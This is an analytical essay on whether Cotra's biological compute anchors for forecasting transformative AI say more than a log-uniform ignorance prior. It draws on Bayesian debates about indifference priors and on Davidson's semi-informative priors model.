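# Do biological compute anchors say more about AI timelines than an ignorance prior?

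## The anchors, their range and the charge against them

Biological anchors are a method for forecasting when very capable AI will arrive. The forecaster takes a quantity from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and uses it as a starting guess for the computation needed to train such an AI. Ajeya Cotra developed the method at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) applied it to transformative AI ("TAI"), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She gave TAI even odds of arriving by about the middle of this century.

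Cotra circulated the report as a draft and warned in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numbers were "very much in flux". It became the standard reference anyway. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander called it "the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s". It also drew a persistent complaint about its range. Cotra's lowest biological quantity is about 10^24 operations and her highest about 10^41, so a critic can fairly ask whether the anchors are any more informative than an ignorance prior.

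### How a quantity of computation becomes a year

Cotra makes her forecast by estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when some developer will be able to buy that much. She measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computer chips perform. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a system.

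She focuses on compute because of how developers build modern AI systems. Holden Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that training is trial and error on a vast scale, and that its cost grows with the size of the model and the difficulty of the task. Compute is also easier to count than data or ideas.

Her procedure has five steps.

1. Estimate the training compute a transformative model would need if researchers had only the algorithms of 2020. The answer is a probability distribution over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the anchors enter here and nowhere else.
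2. Reduce that requirement as algorithms improve. Cotra has it halve every two to three years or so, up to a limit.
3. Project the price of compute. A dollar bought roughly 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and she has the price halve every two and a half years.
4. Project the largest sum anyone will spend on one training run: about $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every two years until it nears 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
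5. Find the year in which the affordable amount overtakes the required amount.

Suppose, for example, that the requirement is 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that algorithmic progress halves it every three years. By 2025 the price of compute has halved twice, so a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP and a budget of $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26, which is thousands of times too little. By 2035 the budget has doubled five times, to $32 billion, and the price has halved four more times, so the biggest affordable run is about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Better algorithms have cut the requirement by a factor of 32 since 2020, to about 3 × 10^29. The biggest affordable run is therefore still slightly too small in 2035, but it reaches the requirement within months.

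Instead of lowering the compute requirement as algorithms improve, forecasters often count the improvement as extra compute. They call the total effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. In the example, 2 × 10^29 FLOP used with algorithms 32 times as efficient as those of 2020 amount to about 6.5 × 10^30 effective FLOP, and the requirement stays at 10^31. Both methods give the same date.

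The example also shows how much the date depends on the compute requirement. With all three trends running, a requirement ten times larger is met only about 2.7 years later, so even an error of three orders of magnitude moves the date by about eight years. Each tenfold increase adds a longer delay from the early 2040s, when spending reaches its ceiling.

Cotra does this for the whole distribution of possible requirements. The probability she reports for a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below what a developer could afford by then.

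### The six anchors

Two of the anchors are simple counts of computation in nature. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumes the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and multiplies this by a billion seconds, roughly the 32 years a person needs to reach peak productivity, to get 10^24 FLOP.

She raises the median from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold increase she describes as somewhat arbitrary. Much confusion about the report comes from missing this adjustment. She argues that people build things less efficiently than nature grows them, that babies may start with useful instincts supplied by evolution, and that AI systems already use far more data than a person does. She estimates that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text.

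Cotra also gives no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduces the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. DeepMind had already trained AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10^23 FLOP for about $1 million. If that amount, or a little more, were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have noticed. These adjustments remove about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raise its median to 10^28 FLOP, four orders of magnitude above the raw biological figure.

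The evolution anchor is the total computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. Cotra estimates the elapsed time at 10^16 seconds. For the animals she uses a drastic simplification, treating the average ancestor as something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second, with 10^21 such creatures alive at any moment. The product is 10^41 FLOP. (Secondary accounts differ: Alexander has 10^43 in one passage of a 2022 essay and 10^45 in his 2026 retrospective. The figure in Cotra's report is 10^41.)

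For the evolution anchor, the median equals the raw figure. Cotra thinks researchers could improve on natural selection in obvious ways, such as by using smaller populations, which would justify a lower median. She doesn't lower it, partly because she may have undercounted evolution's computation elsewhere, and calls this choice "an easy fudge".

Her other four anchors start from the speed of the brain and leave the total to be worked out from machine learning. Cotra supposes that a transformative model would run at about 10^16 FLOP per second of human-equivalent experience, ten times her figure for the brain. A neural network of today's design running at that speed would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Her formula for the cost of training is then

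Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the model's FLOP per second of experience, P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points it must learn from. Cotra takes the exponent α to be about 0.8, on the evidence of existing models, so larger models need more data, though slightly less than in proportion.

H is the effective horizon, the length of experience that makes up one useful data point. More exactly, it is how much a model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change to it was an improvement. This takes almost no time when a model is learning to predict the next word, but might take years when it is learning to run a company. Long tasks don't always need long horizons, though. In Karnofsky's example, a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay one sentence at a time, without ever practising on whole essays. Cotra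 gives the example of OpenAI's system for the video game Dota, which beat human players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty.

But she suspects that learning new skills as fast as people do might require training on episodes that last months or years, because evolution selected for that ability over generations. She calls the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, so she splits the neural-network anchor into short, medium and long versions, each covering three orders of magnitude.

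In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander approximates the formula as 10^30 FLOP for every second of horizon. The middle values of the bands (32 seconds, nine hours and one year) then give roughly 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37 FLOP. Cotra's medians differ slightly because she multiplies entire distributions, not their midpoints.

The genome anchor keeps the brain-like speed and the long horizon but replaces the parameter count with the number of bytes in the human genome, 7.5 × 10^8. The idea is that evolution searched over compact genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers might search in the same way. Cotra is openly sceptical, because such a model would perform millions of operations per parameter at each step, compared with between one and a hundred in present designs, and nobody knows how to build it. She keeps the anchor mostly as a rough guide to how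 much long-horizon learning an ordinary network might need.

| Anchor | Raw biological figure | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms | Spread | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^24 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP (10^27 before the cut) | Standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude in the adjustment, skewed upward | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain speed, 10^15 FLOP per second | 10^31 FLOP | Horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds; model size uncertain by about 3 orders of magnitude either way | 20% |
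| Genome | 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, with brain speed | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | Horizon of 1 to 32 years; narrower overall than the neural-network anchors | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain speed | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | Horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days; model size as above | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain speed | 10^38 FLOP | Horizon of 12 days to 32 years; model size as above | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP | Standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude in the adjustment, skewed downward | 10% |
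| None of these suffices | | | | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She starts with a 90% probability that the evolution anchor's compute, or less, would be enough. Part of her reason is that AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than our ancestors together performed in one second, yet AlphaStar can do much more than the jellyfish-like creatures that were alive in the first second. She then gives 80% to the long-horizon network or something that needs less compute, and divides that 80% among the five hypotheses by plausibility. She concedes that this division depends on intuitions that vary from person to person.

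The anchored distribution is the weighted mixture of the six curves. Combined with the trends in algorithms, prices and spending, it gives the headline forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Ten points of the remaining probability come from Cotra's assumption that transformative AI does not arrive this century if none of the anchors suffices. The rest comes from compute requirements that are still unaffordable in 2100.

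These are dates at which somebody could afford a training run, and the AI itself could arrive earlier or later. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) describes training one huge model as an unusually brute-force route, so its date is a soft upper bound, meaning the true date is probably earlier. However, a developer with enough compute might still lack suitable data or training environments. Cotra guessed that such considerations roughly cancel, and rounded the median to 2050. Cotra's retrospective, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), gives that figure along with a probability of about 15% by 2036.

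### How wide is the range?

The anchors range from 10^24 to 10^41, a span of seventeen orders of magnitude. In his 2022 essay, Alexander imagines a pessimist who concludes that this range "barely constrains our expectations at all".

The figure of twenty orders of magnitude also appears in this dispute. Cotra writes that the evolution anchor is "almost twenty orders of magnitude" beyond anything affordable in 2020, which compares the anchor with a budget rather than with another anchor. Twenty is also the gap between two weeks of brain activity (1.2 million seconds at 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 10^21 FLOP) and the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP. But Cotra has no two-week anchor, and the correct figure for the quantities she uses is seventeen.

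Even seventeen orders of magnitude overstates the disagreement among Cotra's estimates, because that figure compares the raw biological quantities. The medians in her model run from 10^28 to 10^41, a range of thirteen orders of magnitude, and the four anchors between those ends carry three quarters of the weight. The smaller range helps Cotra less than it may seem to, because each median is the middle of a wide distribution, and thirteen orders of magnitude at 2.7 years each still come to 35 years, before allowing for the slowdown once spending reaches its ceiling.

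### The charge in three parts

Critics who object to the width of the range tend to treat three claims as one. Each claim needs different evidence, and one could be true while the others are false.

One objection is that the anchors' range is wide enough to fit any date. A forecaster who put all the weight on the lifetime anchor would expect transformative AI in the late 2020s, while one who put it all on the evolution anchor would expect it around the end of the century, if at all. Biology doesn't determine the weights, so a forecaster with a favourite year can probably find weights that produce it, perhaps without noticing.

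Alexander tested how far the median moves by putting his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet. He raised the weights on the lifetime and evolution anchors to 20% each, dropped one anchor entirely, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth of hers, and changed the assumed rates of economic growth, algorithmic progress and price decline. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, a smaller shift than the charge would suggest. The test is weaker than it looks, however, because the faster algorithmic progress he assumed offsets some of the effect of his slower price declines and lower spending.

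*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* applies a harsher test. It keeps Cotra's distribution of required compute but replaces her trends in hardware costs, spending and algorithms with superforecasters' predictions from a tournament on existential risk. Superforecasters are people with strong records of prediction. With their trends, the median moves to around 2090, four decades later. This supports the critics' claim that the forecast as a whole is flexible, but much of that flexibility comes from the growth trends, which don't depend on biology.

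A more damaging charge is that the anchors add no information to an ignorance prior. A forecaster who knows no biology could give every order of magnitude between 10^24 and 10^41 the same probability, which is called a log-uniform prior. Combining this prior with Cotra's trends in prices, spending and algorithms also produces a curve of dates. If that curve looks much like the one from the anchors, then the dates come mainly from the trends and the biology adds little.

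Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. The moon travels through space and is very large, so the scientist extrapolates the growth of ships to estimate when they will be as big as the moon. The calculation is careful and the anchor is a real measurement, but it has no bearing on when space travel will begin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of Cotra's method, holds that the amount of computation nature used is similarly irrelevant to how much engineers will need.

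Agreement with other forecasts can add to the same suspicion. Four of Cotra's six anchors lead to dates within twenty years of 2050. When Alexander was writing, the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2052, and an earlier survey of 352 AI experts had given 2062. This agreement is weak support for the genome anchor if people with no particular method were already saying "around 2050", especially when the forecaster picks the weights, though it could also mean that several methods are converging on the truth. David Roodman's main criticism of an early draft, quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of its "ecumenical" approach.

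Finally, critics argue that the framework cannot be refuted. It gives some probability to nearly every decade of the century and reserves a tenth for the chance that all its anchors are too low. Karnofsky reports Cotra's warning that the model is probably too aggressive about the next few years and too conservative about dates more than fifty years away, so a forecaster could explain a surprise in either direction. If an observation contradicts an anchor, the forecaster can lower its weight, lengthen a horizon or change a halving time and keep the framework.

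Admirers have described the same property as a strength. In a review beneath Cotra's announcement, one reader praised the model for assuming hardly anything, since someone who thinks data will be the bottleneck can move the distribution of required compute to the right and use the rest unchanged. A framework that can express every opinion about AI is convenient for comparing opinions, but no arrival date could count against it. Cotra's own version is easier to test, because in 2020 she specified weights, halving times and prices that other people can check.

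## What probability theory says about not knowing the scale of a number

To compare the anchors with ignorance, we have to express ignorance as a probability distribution. The usual candidate is the log-uniform prior. Statisticians and philosophers have argued about such distributions for about two centuries, and many doubt that any distribution can express ignorance.

### Equal chances of what?

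The argument starts from the principle of indifference, under which a person with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them equal probabilities. This works for dice, but it gives conflicting answers when the possibilities can be listed in more than one way. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) repeats an example about life near the star Sirius. Someone who lists two possibilities (life or no life) gives life a probability of one half, but someone who knows no more about Sirius could list three (life, planets without life, no planets) and give it one third.

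The problem is worse for continuous quantities. Suppose we know only that the compute requirement lies between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP. Spreading probability evenly over the number of FLOP puts 90% of it above 10^40, because nine tenths of the range lies there. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm gives each of the seventeen orders of magnitude about 6%. Spreading it evenly over the reciprocal (the fraction of the required compute that one FLOP provides, an odd but legitimate measure) puts 90% between 10^24 and 10^25. The same ignorance can therefore imply a 90% chance that transformative AI needs an evolution-sized training run, or a 90% chance that it needs little more than a human lifetime's worth of computation.

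A flat prior is flat only in the variable someone chose for it. Kass and Wasserman point out that the principle of indifference requires a privileged way of describing the quantity but doesn't supply one.

### The case for 1/x

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist who helped found modern Bayesian statistics, proposed that a quantity that can take any positive value should have a probability density proportional to 1/x. His main reason was that this rule gives the same distribution whether it is applied to x or to a power of x: if y = x^m, then dy/y = m dx/x. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008) cites his example from physics, where some experiments measure the charge of the electron, e, and others measure e². A physicist's ignorance shouldn't depend on which experiment she runs. Setting m = −1 shows that the rule also gives the same distribution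 whether it is applied to FLOP or to their reciprocal.

It doesn't hold under every change of variable, though, as Jeffreys acknowledged. The physicist Edwin Jaynes looked for a better foundation in *Prior Probabilities* (1968). There he imagines two observers who time the same random events with watches that run at different speeds. Neither knows anything about how often the events occur. Their figures for the rate will differ by a constant factor, but Jaynes argues that they should start from the same prior because they are equally ignorant.

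The argument carries over to compute. One forecaster counts the requirement as x FLOP, while another uses a different unit and gets x' = qx. Call their priors f and g. They are describing the same event, so f(x) dx = g(x') dx'. They are also equally ignorant, so f and g are the same function. Putting the two conditions together gives

f(x) = q f(qx)

and setting x = 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q for every positive q, which is the 1/x density. With any other density, changing the unit would change the forecaster's opinion, and she would have to admit that she knew something about the scale after all.

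Integrating a density of C/x from a to b gives a probability of C ln(b/a), which depends only on the ratio of b to a. Each order of magnitude therefore gets the same probability. The interval from 10^24 to 10^25 is as probable as the interval from 10^40 to 10^41, although the second is 10^16 times as wide. The distribution is called log-uniform because the density of log x is constant. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) counts percentage increases in compute instead of absolute ones for a similar reason.

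### The missing endpoints

C ln(b/a) grows without limit as a approaches zero or b approaches infinity, so no value of C makes the total probability equal one. Statisticians call such a density improper. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau note that treating it as a probability distribution anyway gives every finite range a probability of zero, which is hard to reconcile with a claim to know nothing. Jeffreys accepted this result and answered that zero probability does not mean impossibility.

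In much of statistics this does little harm, because the data soon outweigh the prior. Giulio D'Agostini, in *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data*, tells physicists to read the improper density as the limit of a proper one that extends several orders of magnitude around the values of interest. This is sensible if the physicist knows roughly where those values are. Jaynes likewise concedes that real problems always come with some knowledge of scale, since changing scale from an atom to a galaxy does not turn any earthly problem into an equivalent one, and that the argument for 1/x therefore holds only within the range where we are actually ignorant of the scale.

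Kass and Wasserman warn that trusting any default prior is dangerous when the sample is small. When Cotra wrote, nobody had trained a transformative AI system, so all the evidence consisted of systems that fell short, and there were no successes to correct a poorly chosen prior.

So a forecaster who wants a usable log-uniform prior has to pick a lower limit a and an upper limit b, which gives

p(x) = 1 / (x ln(b/a)), for x between a and b.

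Those two numbers determine the whole distribution, and its median is the square root of ab. With limits of 10^24 and 10^41, the median is about 3 × 10^32 FLOP, and there is a 41% chance that the requirement is below 10^31. If b rises to 10^60, the median becomes 10^42 and the chance of a requirement below 10^31 drops to 19%. The derivation of 1/x gives no reason to choose one upper limit over the other.

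The lower limit can come from experience. Cotra's cut-off of 10^23 FLOP came from AlphaStar, so a forecaster in 2020 could start there without using any biology. The upper limit is harder to set because no failed experiment establishes a maximum for what might be required. A critic could avoid naming one by putting every requirement too large for anyone to afford this century into a single category, but would still need the same missing information to decide how much probability that category deserves.

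A log-uniform prior from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP takes its limits from the lifetime and evolution anchors, so it already uses biological information. This weakens the charge that the anchors add nothing to an ignorance prior. If the prior gives much the same dates as Cotra's weighted mixture, her weights and four middle anchors may add little. That would not show that biology adds little, because without the evolution anchor, whose use as a limit is disputed, critics would need another source for the upper limit.

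### Objections to ignorance priors

Some philosophers think ignorance priors have a more basic problem than the choice of endpoints. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen describes how "indifference disintegrated into paradox" and concludes that the ideal of logical probability, in which evidence alone fixes the probabilities, is impossible.

Joseph Bertrand gave the classic case in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. If "random" means joining two random points on the circumference, the answer is one third. If it means choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is one half. If it means choosing the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is one quarter.

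Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, tried to show that Bertrand's problem has a single answer, using the same kind of reasoning he had used for 1/x. He argued that because Bertrand never specified the circle's size or position, the answer must not depend on either, and that only the answer 1/2 meets this condition. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that Jaynes's method can also produce each of the rival answers. Nicholas Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference* (2007), finds only two possible ways to resolve the paradox: showing that the wording combines several different problems, or showing that it poses one problem with one answer. He argues that Louis Marinoff, the main proponent of the first approach, fails.

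The objection closest to the case of compute comes from the philosopher of science John Norton, whose *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008) takes up an old puzzle about a glass of wine and water. We know only that the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. A flat prior on that ratio gives a probability of two thirds that there is more water than wine. But the ratio of wine to water also lies between 1/2 and 2, and a flat prior on that ratio gives a probability of one third that there is more water than wine. The two descriptions are exactly symmetric, so there can be no reason to prefer either.

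A 1/x density respects the symmetry and gives the sensible answer of one half, but Norton points out that infinitely many other densities respect it too. He also disputes Jaynes's argument from units. If one observer measures in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that one figure will be sixty times the other, so they are not in the same state of knowledge. Jaynes has to assume that this difference doesn't matter. That assumption is plausible, and for FLOP it seems fairly harmless, but it is a weaker basis than the perfect symmetry of the wine and the water.

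Norton then shows that greater ignorance makes the problem worse. If someone knows only that a number x lies between 0 and 1, replacing x with 1 − x leaves the problem looking the same, so x should be as likely to fall below 0.5 as above it. Replacing x with 1 − √(2x − x²) also leaves the problem looking the same, but it makes the chance of falling below 0.5 equal to the chance of falling above 0.134. Both can hold only if x has no chance of lying between 0.134 and 0.5. Repeating the argument from other starting points gives the rest of the range zero probability too. Jaynes had admitted a similar difficulty with the wine and water problem, which he thought left so much unspecified that no solution could satisfy every symmetry.

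Norton concludes that complete ignorance exists but is not a probability distribution. A completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every proposition that could be either true or false. Someone this ignorant about compute would believe "the requirement is below 10^30" exactly as much as "the requirement is below 10^35". No log-uniform prior covering those values can represent this state, because it assigns some probability to the range between them. Norton would call such a prior a "partial ignorance prior" at best.

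Defenders of these priors mostly reply by claiming less for them. Kass and Wasserman say that in practice people use scientific judgement to choose a sensible description of the problem, and that the existence of other descriptions seldom matters much. They also show that Jeffreys came to regard his priors as conventions, like units of measurement, which scientists could settle by international agreement. When the statistician Leonard Savage objected that nobody had managed to define "know nothing", Jeffreys answered, "but who needs a definition?" Jaynes, by contrast, considered complete ignorance an idealisation that a full theory needs, as arithmetic needs zero.

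The modest reply is good enough for forecasting AI. It is practical to describe compute by its logarithm because the amount developers can afford grows by a roughly constant factor each year. But a prior that rests on convention and judgement is a poor neutral baseline for measuring everyone else's knowledge. It is better to treat the log-uniform prior as a rival forecast that uses only two numbers.

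### Measuring the difference in bits

Entropy is a measure of how uncertain a distribution is. For a list of possibilities with probabilities p1, p2 and so on, it is

H = −Σ p log2 p

in units of bits. Twenty equally likely orders of magnitude have an entropy of log2 20, or 4.3 bits. That is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions someone would need to ask to find the right one. An even spread has the highest entropy possible for a given list.

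For continuous quantities, entropy inherits the problem of the flat prior. The density with the highest entropy is flat in x if the forecaster calculates in x, and flat in log x if she calculates in log x. Jaynes repaired this by measuring the distribution against a stated reference density. With the sign reversed, his formula becomes relative entropy:

D = ∫ p(x) log2 [p(x)/q(x)] dx

Here p is the forecast and q is the distribution it is compared with. A change of variable multiplies p and q by the same factor, which cancels, so D stays the same.

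Here q is a log-uniform prior over twenty orders of magnitude, slightly more than the seventeen between the raw anchors, and p is a bell curve in log10 FLOP centred in the middle of that range. A bell curve with standard deviation s has an entropy of about log2 s + 2.05 bits, and D is 4.3 bits minus that entropy.

| Standard deviation, orders of magnitude | Entropy, bits | Gain over the log-uniform prior, bits | Width of an equally uncertain log-uniform prior | Score if the truth is at the centre | Score if the truth is six orders away |
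|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 8.3 orders | +2.0 | −4.5 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 12.4 orders | +1.4 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 16.5 orders | +1.0 | −0.6 |

(The calculation ignores the small part of each curve beyond the ends of the range. Cutting it off matters only for the widest curve, whose gain rises to nearly 0.4 bits.)

A forecaster gains one bit of information by ruling out half of the orders of magnitude and staying ignorant among the rest. A curve with a standard deviation of 4 orders provides much less than that. It is about as uncertain as a log-uniform prior over 16.5 orders instead of twenty, so it narrows the range by less than a fifth. With a standard deviation of 2, the equivalent range is about eight orders, less than half of the original twenty, which makes the forecast substantially informative.

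The gain also depends on the prior's endpoints. Over seventeen orders of magnitude, the same three curves gain about 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 bits. Widening the range from twenty orders to forty adds one bit to each curve's gain without any new information about AI. A statement such as "the anchors are worth half a bit" therefore means little unless the range is given.

The gain in the table is the average a forecaster can expect if her own curve is correct. Her actual score depends on the true value, and the last two columns show it for two cases. The score is log2 of the ratio of her curve's probability density at the true value to the log-uniform prior's. Suppose she centres a curve with a standard deviation of 2 on 10^32 FLOP and the requirement turns out to be 10^38. Her density there is about a twenty-third of the prior's, a loss of 4.5 bits. The log-uniform prior scores better than her curve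 whenever the true value is more than about 3.3 orders of magnitude from her centre. Wider curves reduce both the loss when she is wrong and the gain when she is right.

Relative entropy thus measures how much a forecaster claims to know, but no calculation from her distribution alone can show whether she knows it.

### Does doubt favour a later date?

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a dialogue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), rejects the argument that a forecaster who might be wrong should move towards higher entropy. Yudkowsky gives this argument to Humbali, a character he invented to refute. AGI means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person.

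Yudkowsky expects AGI well before Cotra's median of 2050. Humbali argues that someone who expects it sooner puts more probability on each of the coming years, so Yudkowsky's distribution has lower entropy than Cotra's. To the extent that Yudkowsky might be wrong, Humbali concludes, he should move towards maximum entropy, and so towards a later median. This argument rests only on the admission that one might be mistaken and a fact about entropy, without any claim about AI.

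Yudkowsky replies that the argument proves too much. Imagine a forecaster whose median for AGI is 50,000 years away. She might have used an ignorance prior of her own, reasoning that our species has gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so perhaps it will take about as long again. Her distribution has far higher entropy than Humbali's, so by his reasoning it is humbler. Yet it implies roughly 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, and Humbali admits he would call anyone who said that overconfident. He falls back on the view that a median about thirty years away is as uncertain as a person can realistically be. That view doesn't follow from entropy; it is his own opinion, presented as the base rate to which everyone else should revert.

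Humbali is right that a forecaster who doubts her model should give some weight to alternatives, and if those are vague, her forecast will usually get wider. But the direction in which her median moves depends on the alternatives. Suppose she gives 70% to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude and 30% to a log-uniform prior from 10^24 to 10^44 FLOP. If her curve is centred on 10^30, the mixture raises her median to about 10^30.4. If it is centred on 10^38, the mixture lowers her median to about 10^37.6, which makes her forecast earlier. If the best alternative is a sharper model than her own, moving towards it can even narrow her forecast, lowering its entropy.

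The same reply applies to a critic who thinks every forecaster who doubts Cotra's anchors should fall back on the log-uniform prior. Doubting the anchors is a reason to look for the next-best account of how much compute AI needs, and that account could put the requirement anywhere. Yudkowsky thinks her estimates are worthless for timing AGI, but he still says people shouldn't in general criticise others for trying to concentrate their probability more narrowly, because learning about the world involves doing that. He worries about people concentrating it in the wrong place, which they usually discover when they observe something their model had all but ruled out. When two people's models differ, he recommends that they look for a feasible test for which the models predict different results.

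## The anchored forecast calculated beside a log-uniform one

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, made the comparison needed to test the critics' charge, though for a different purpose. In his report on "semi-informative priors", he tries to forecast AGI while assuming as little as possible about how AI works. In one part, he runs a model built on the lifetime anchor, another built on the evolution anchor, and a log-uniform prior, all with the same assumptions about spending. The log-uniform prior gives the highest chance of AGI by 2036.

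### Learning from failure

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Since then she has heard only how much effort goes into AI each year, and that nobody has built AGI. He asks what she should believe in 2021.

The traditional tool for such problems is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and starts with every value of that chance equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). After 64 years without success, the isolated forecaster would put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 20%.

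But the rule is wildly optimistic at the start. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson therefore uses a more general rule:

chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/s)

Here 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, and s (the number of "virtual successes") controls how slowly failures reduce the chance of success. If the first trial has a 1/100 chance of success, then after 100 failures the next trial's chance is 1/200 when s is 1, but 1/110 when s is 10. Davidson mostly sets s to 1. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials, after n failures, is then m/(N + n + m − 1).

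N matters most, and he can only estimate it by analogy. He looks at ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields have tried to build, at inventions that transformed work and society, and at how long famous mathematical conjectures stayed open. His central value for N is 300 years, which gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2%, for the sixteen years to 2036. Raising N from 100 to 1,000 lowers the probability from 9% to 1.5%.

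Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system, rather than as a year. Every tenfold increase in compute then contains about 231 trials, whatever the starting amount. Because compute grows quickly, a decade contains many trials, and his central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 15%.

### Four models on the same budget

For the compute version, Davidson starts from GPT-3, whose training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $4.6 million. He assumes that the price of compute falls by two orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2036. The largest training run of 2036 costs $100 million in his conservative case and $100 billion in his aggressive case. The conservative budget is about 22 times GPT-3's, or 1.3 orders of magnitude larger. Adding the two orders from cheaper compute gives a total increase in training compute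 of 3.3 orders of magnitude. The aggressive budget gives an increase of 6.3 orders.

He then needs a probability for each step along the way, and gets it in four ways.

The model without biology converts research effort into equivalent compute. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition task 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years in AI roughly doubled over the same period. Davidson therefore treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute, and reuses the first-trial probability he had chosen from the history of technology.

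For the lifetime model, he assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time training compute reaches 10^24 FLOP, and he counts failures from 1956, beginning with one dollar's worth of computation. For the evolution model, he assumes a 50% chance by 10^41 FLOP and starts counting at 10^21 FLOP, the amount of computation a brain does in two weeks. He gives AGI no chance below that amount. He reasons that the first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least a couple of weeks to debug it.

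His log-uniform prior runs between the same limits, 10^21 and 10^41, with 20% set aside for requirements beyond the evolution anchor.

| Model | Main assumption | AGI by 2036, $100 million run | AGI by 2036, $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biology | First-trial probability from the history of technology | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime | 50% by 10^24 FLOP, failures counted from 1956 | 8.9% | 16% |
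| Evolution | 50% by 10^41 FLOP, failures counted from 10^21 FLOP | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 80% spread evenly from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP | 15% | 29% |

Davidson says he doesn't literally believe any of the biological hypotheses. He includes them because their results roughly match those of his other methods. That agreement is fairly weak support, since all four models share the same spending and price assumptions and measure progress in orders of magnitude.

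### Why the flattest prior gives the highest figures

It seems odd that an ignorance prior is the most bullish of the four. The calculation is short enough to do by hand.

Between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP there are twenty orders of magnitude. With 20% reserved for larger requirements, each order gets 4%. Davidson counts 2.7 orders as already tried without success, which removes 10.8% and leaves 89.2%. An advance of 3.3 orders then has a probability of 13.2/89.2, or 14.8%, and an advance of 6.3 orders has 25.2/89.2, or 28.3%. His published figures are 15% and 29%, so the second is out by a point, presumably from rounding. (GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP is really 2.5 orders above 10^21, and using 2.5 makes almost no difference.)

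In other words, the chance of AGI during an advance of *a* orders of magnitude is about *a*/22.5. In the evolution model, with trials measured in orders of magnitude, N is 20 and n is 2.5, so the chance is *a*/(22.5 + *a*). That gives 12.8% and 21.9%, matching the table. In the lifetime model, the chance is roughly *a*/(35.5 + *a*), because the model also counts as failures the eighteen or so orders of magnitude between a dollar's worth of computation in 1956 and GPT-3. That gives 8.5% and 15%, slightly under Davidson's figures.

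The lifetime model had already given AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2020, so its estimate drops sharply once we account for AGI not having arrived. For the evolution model, only two and a half orders of magnitude of compute have been tried without producing AGI.

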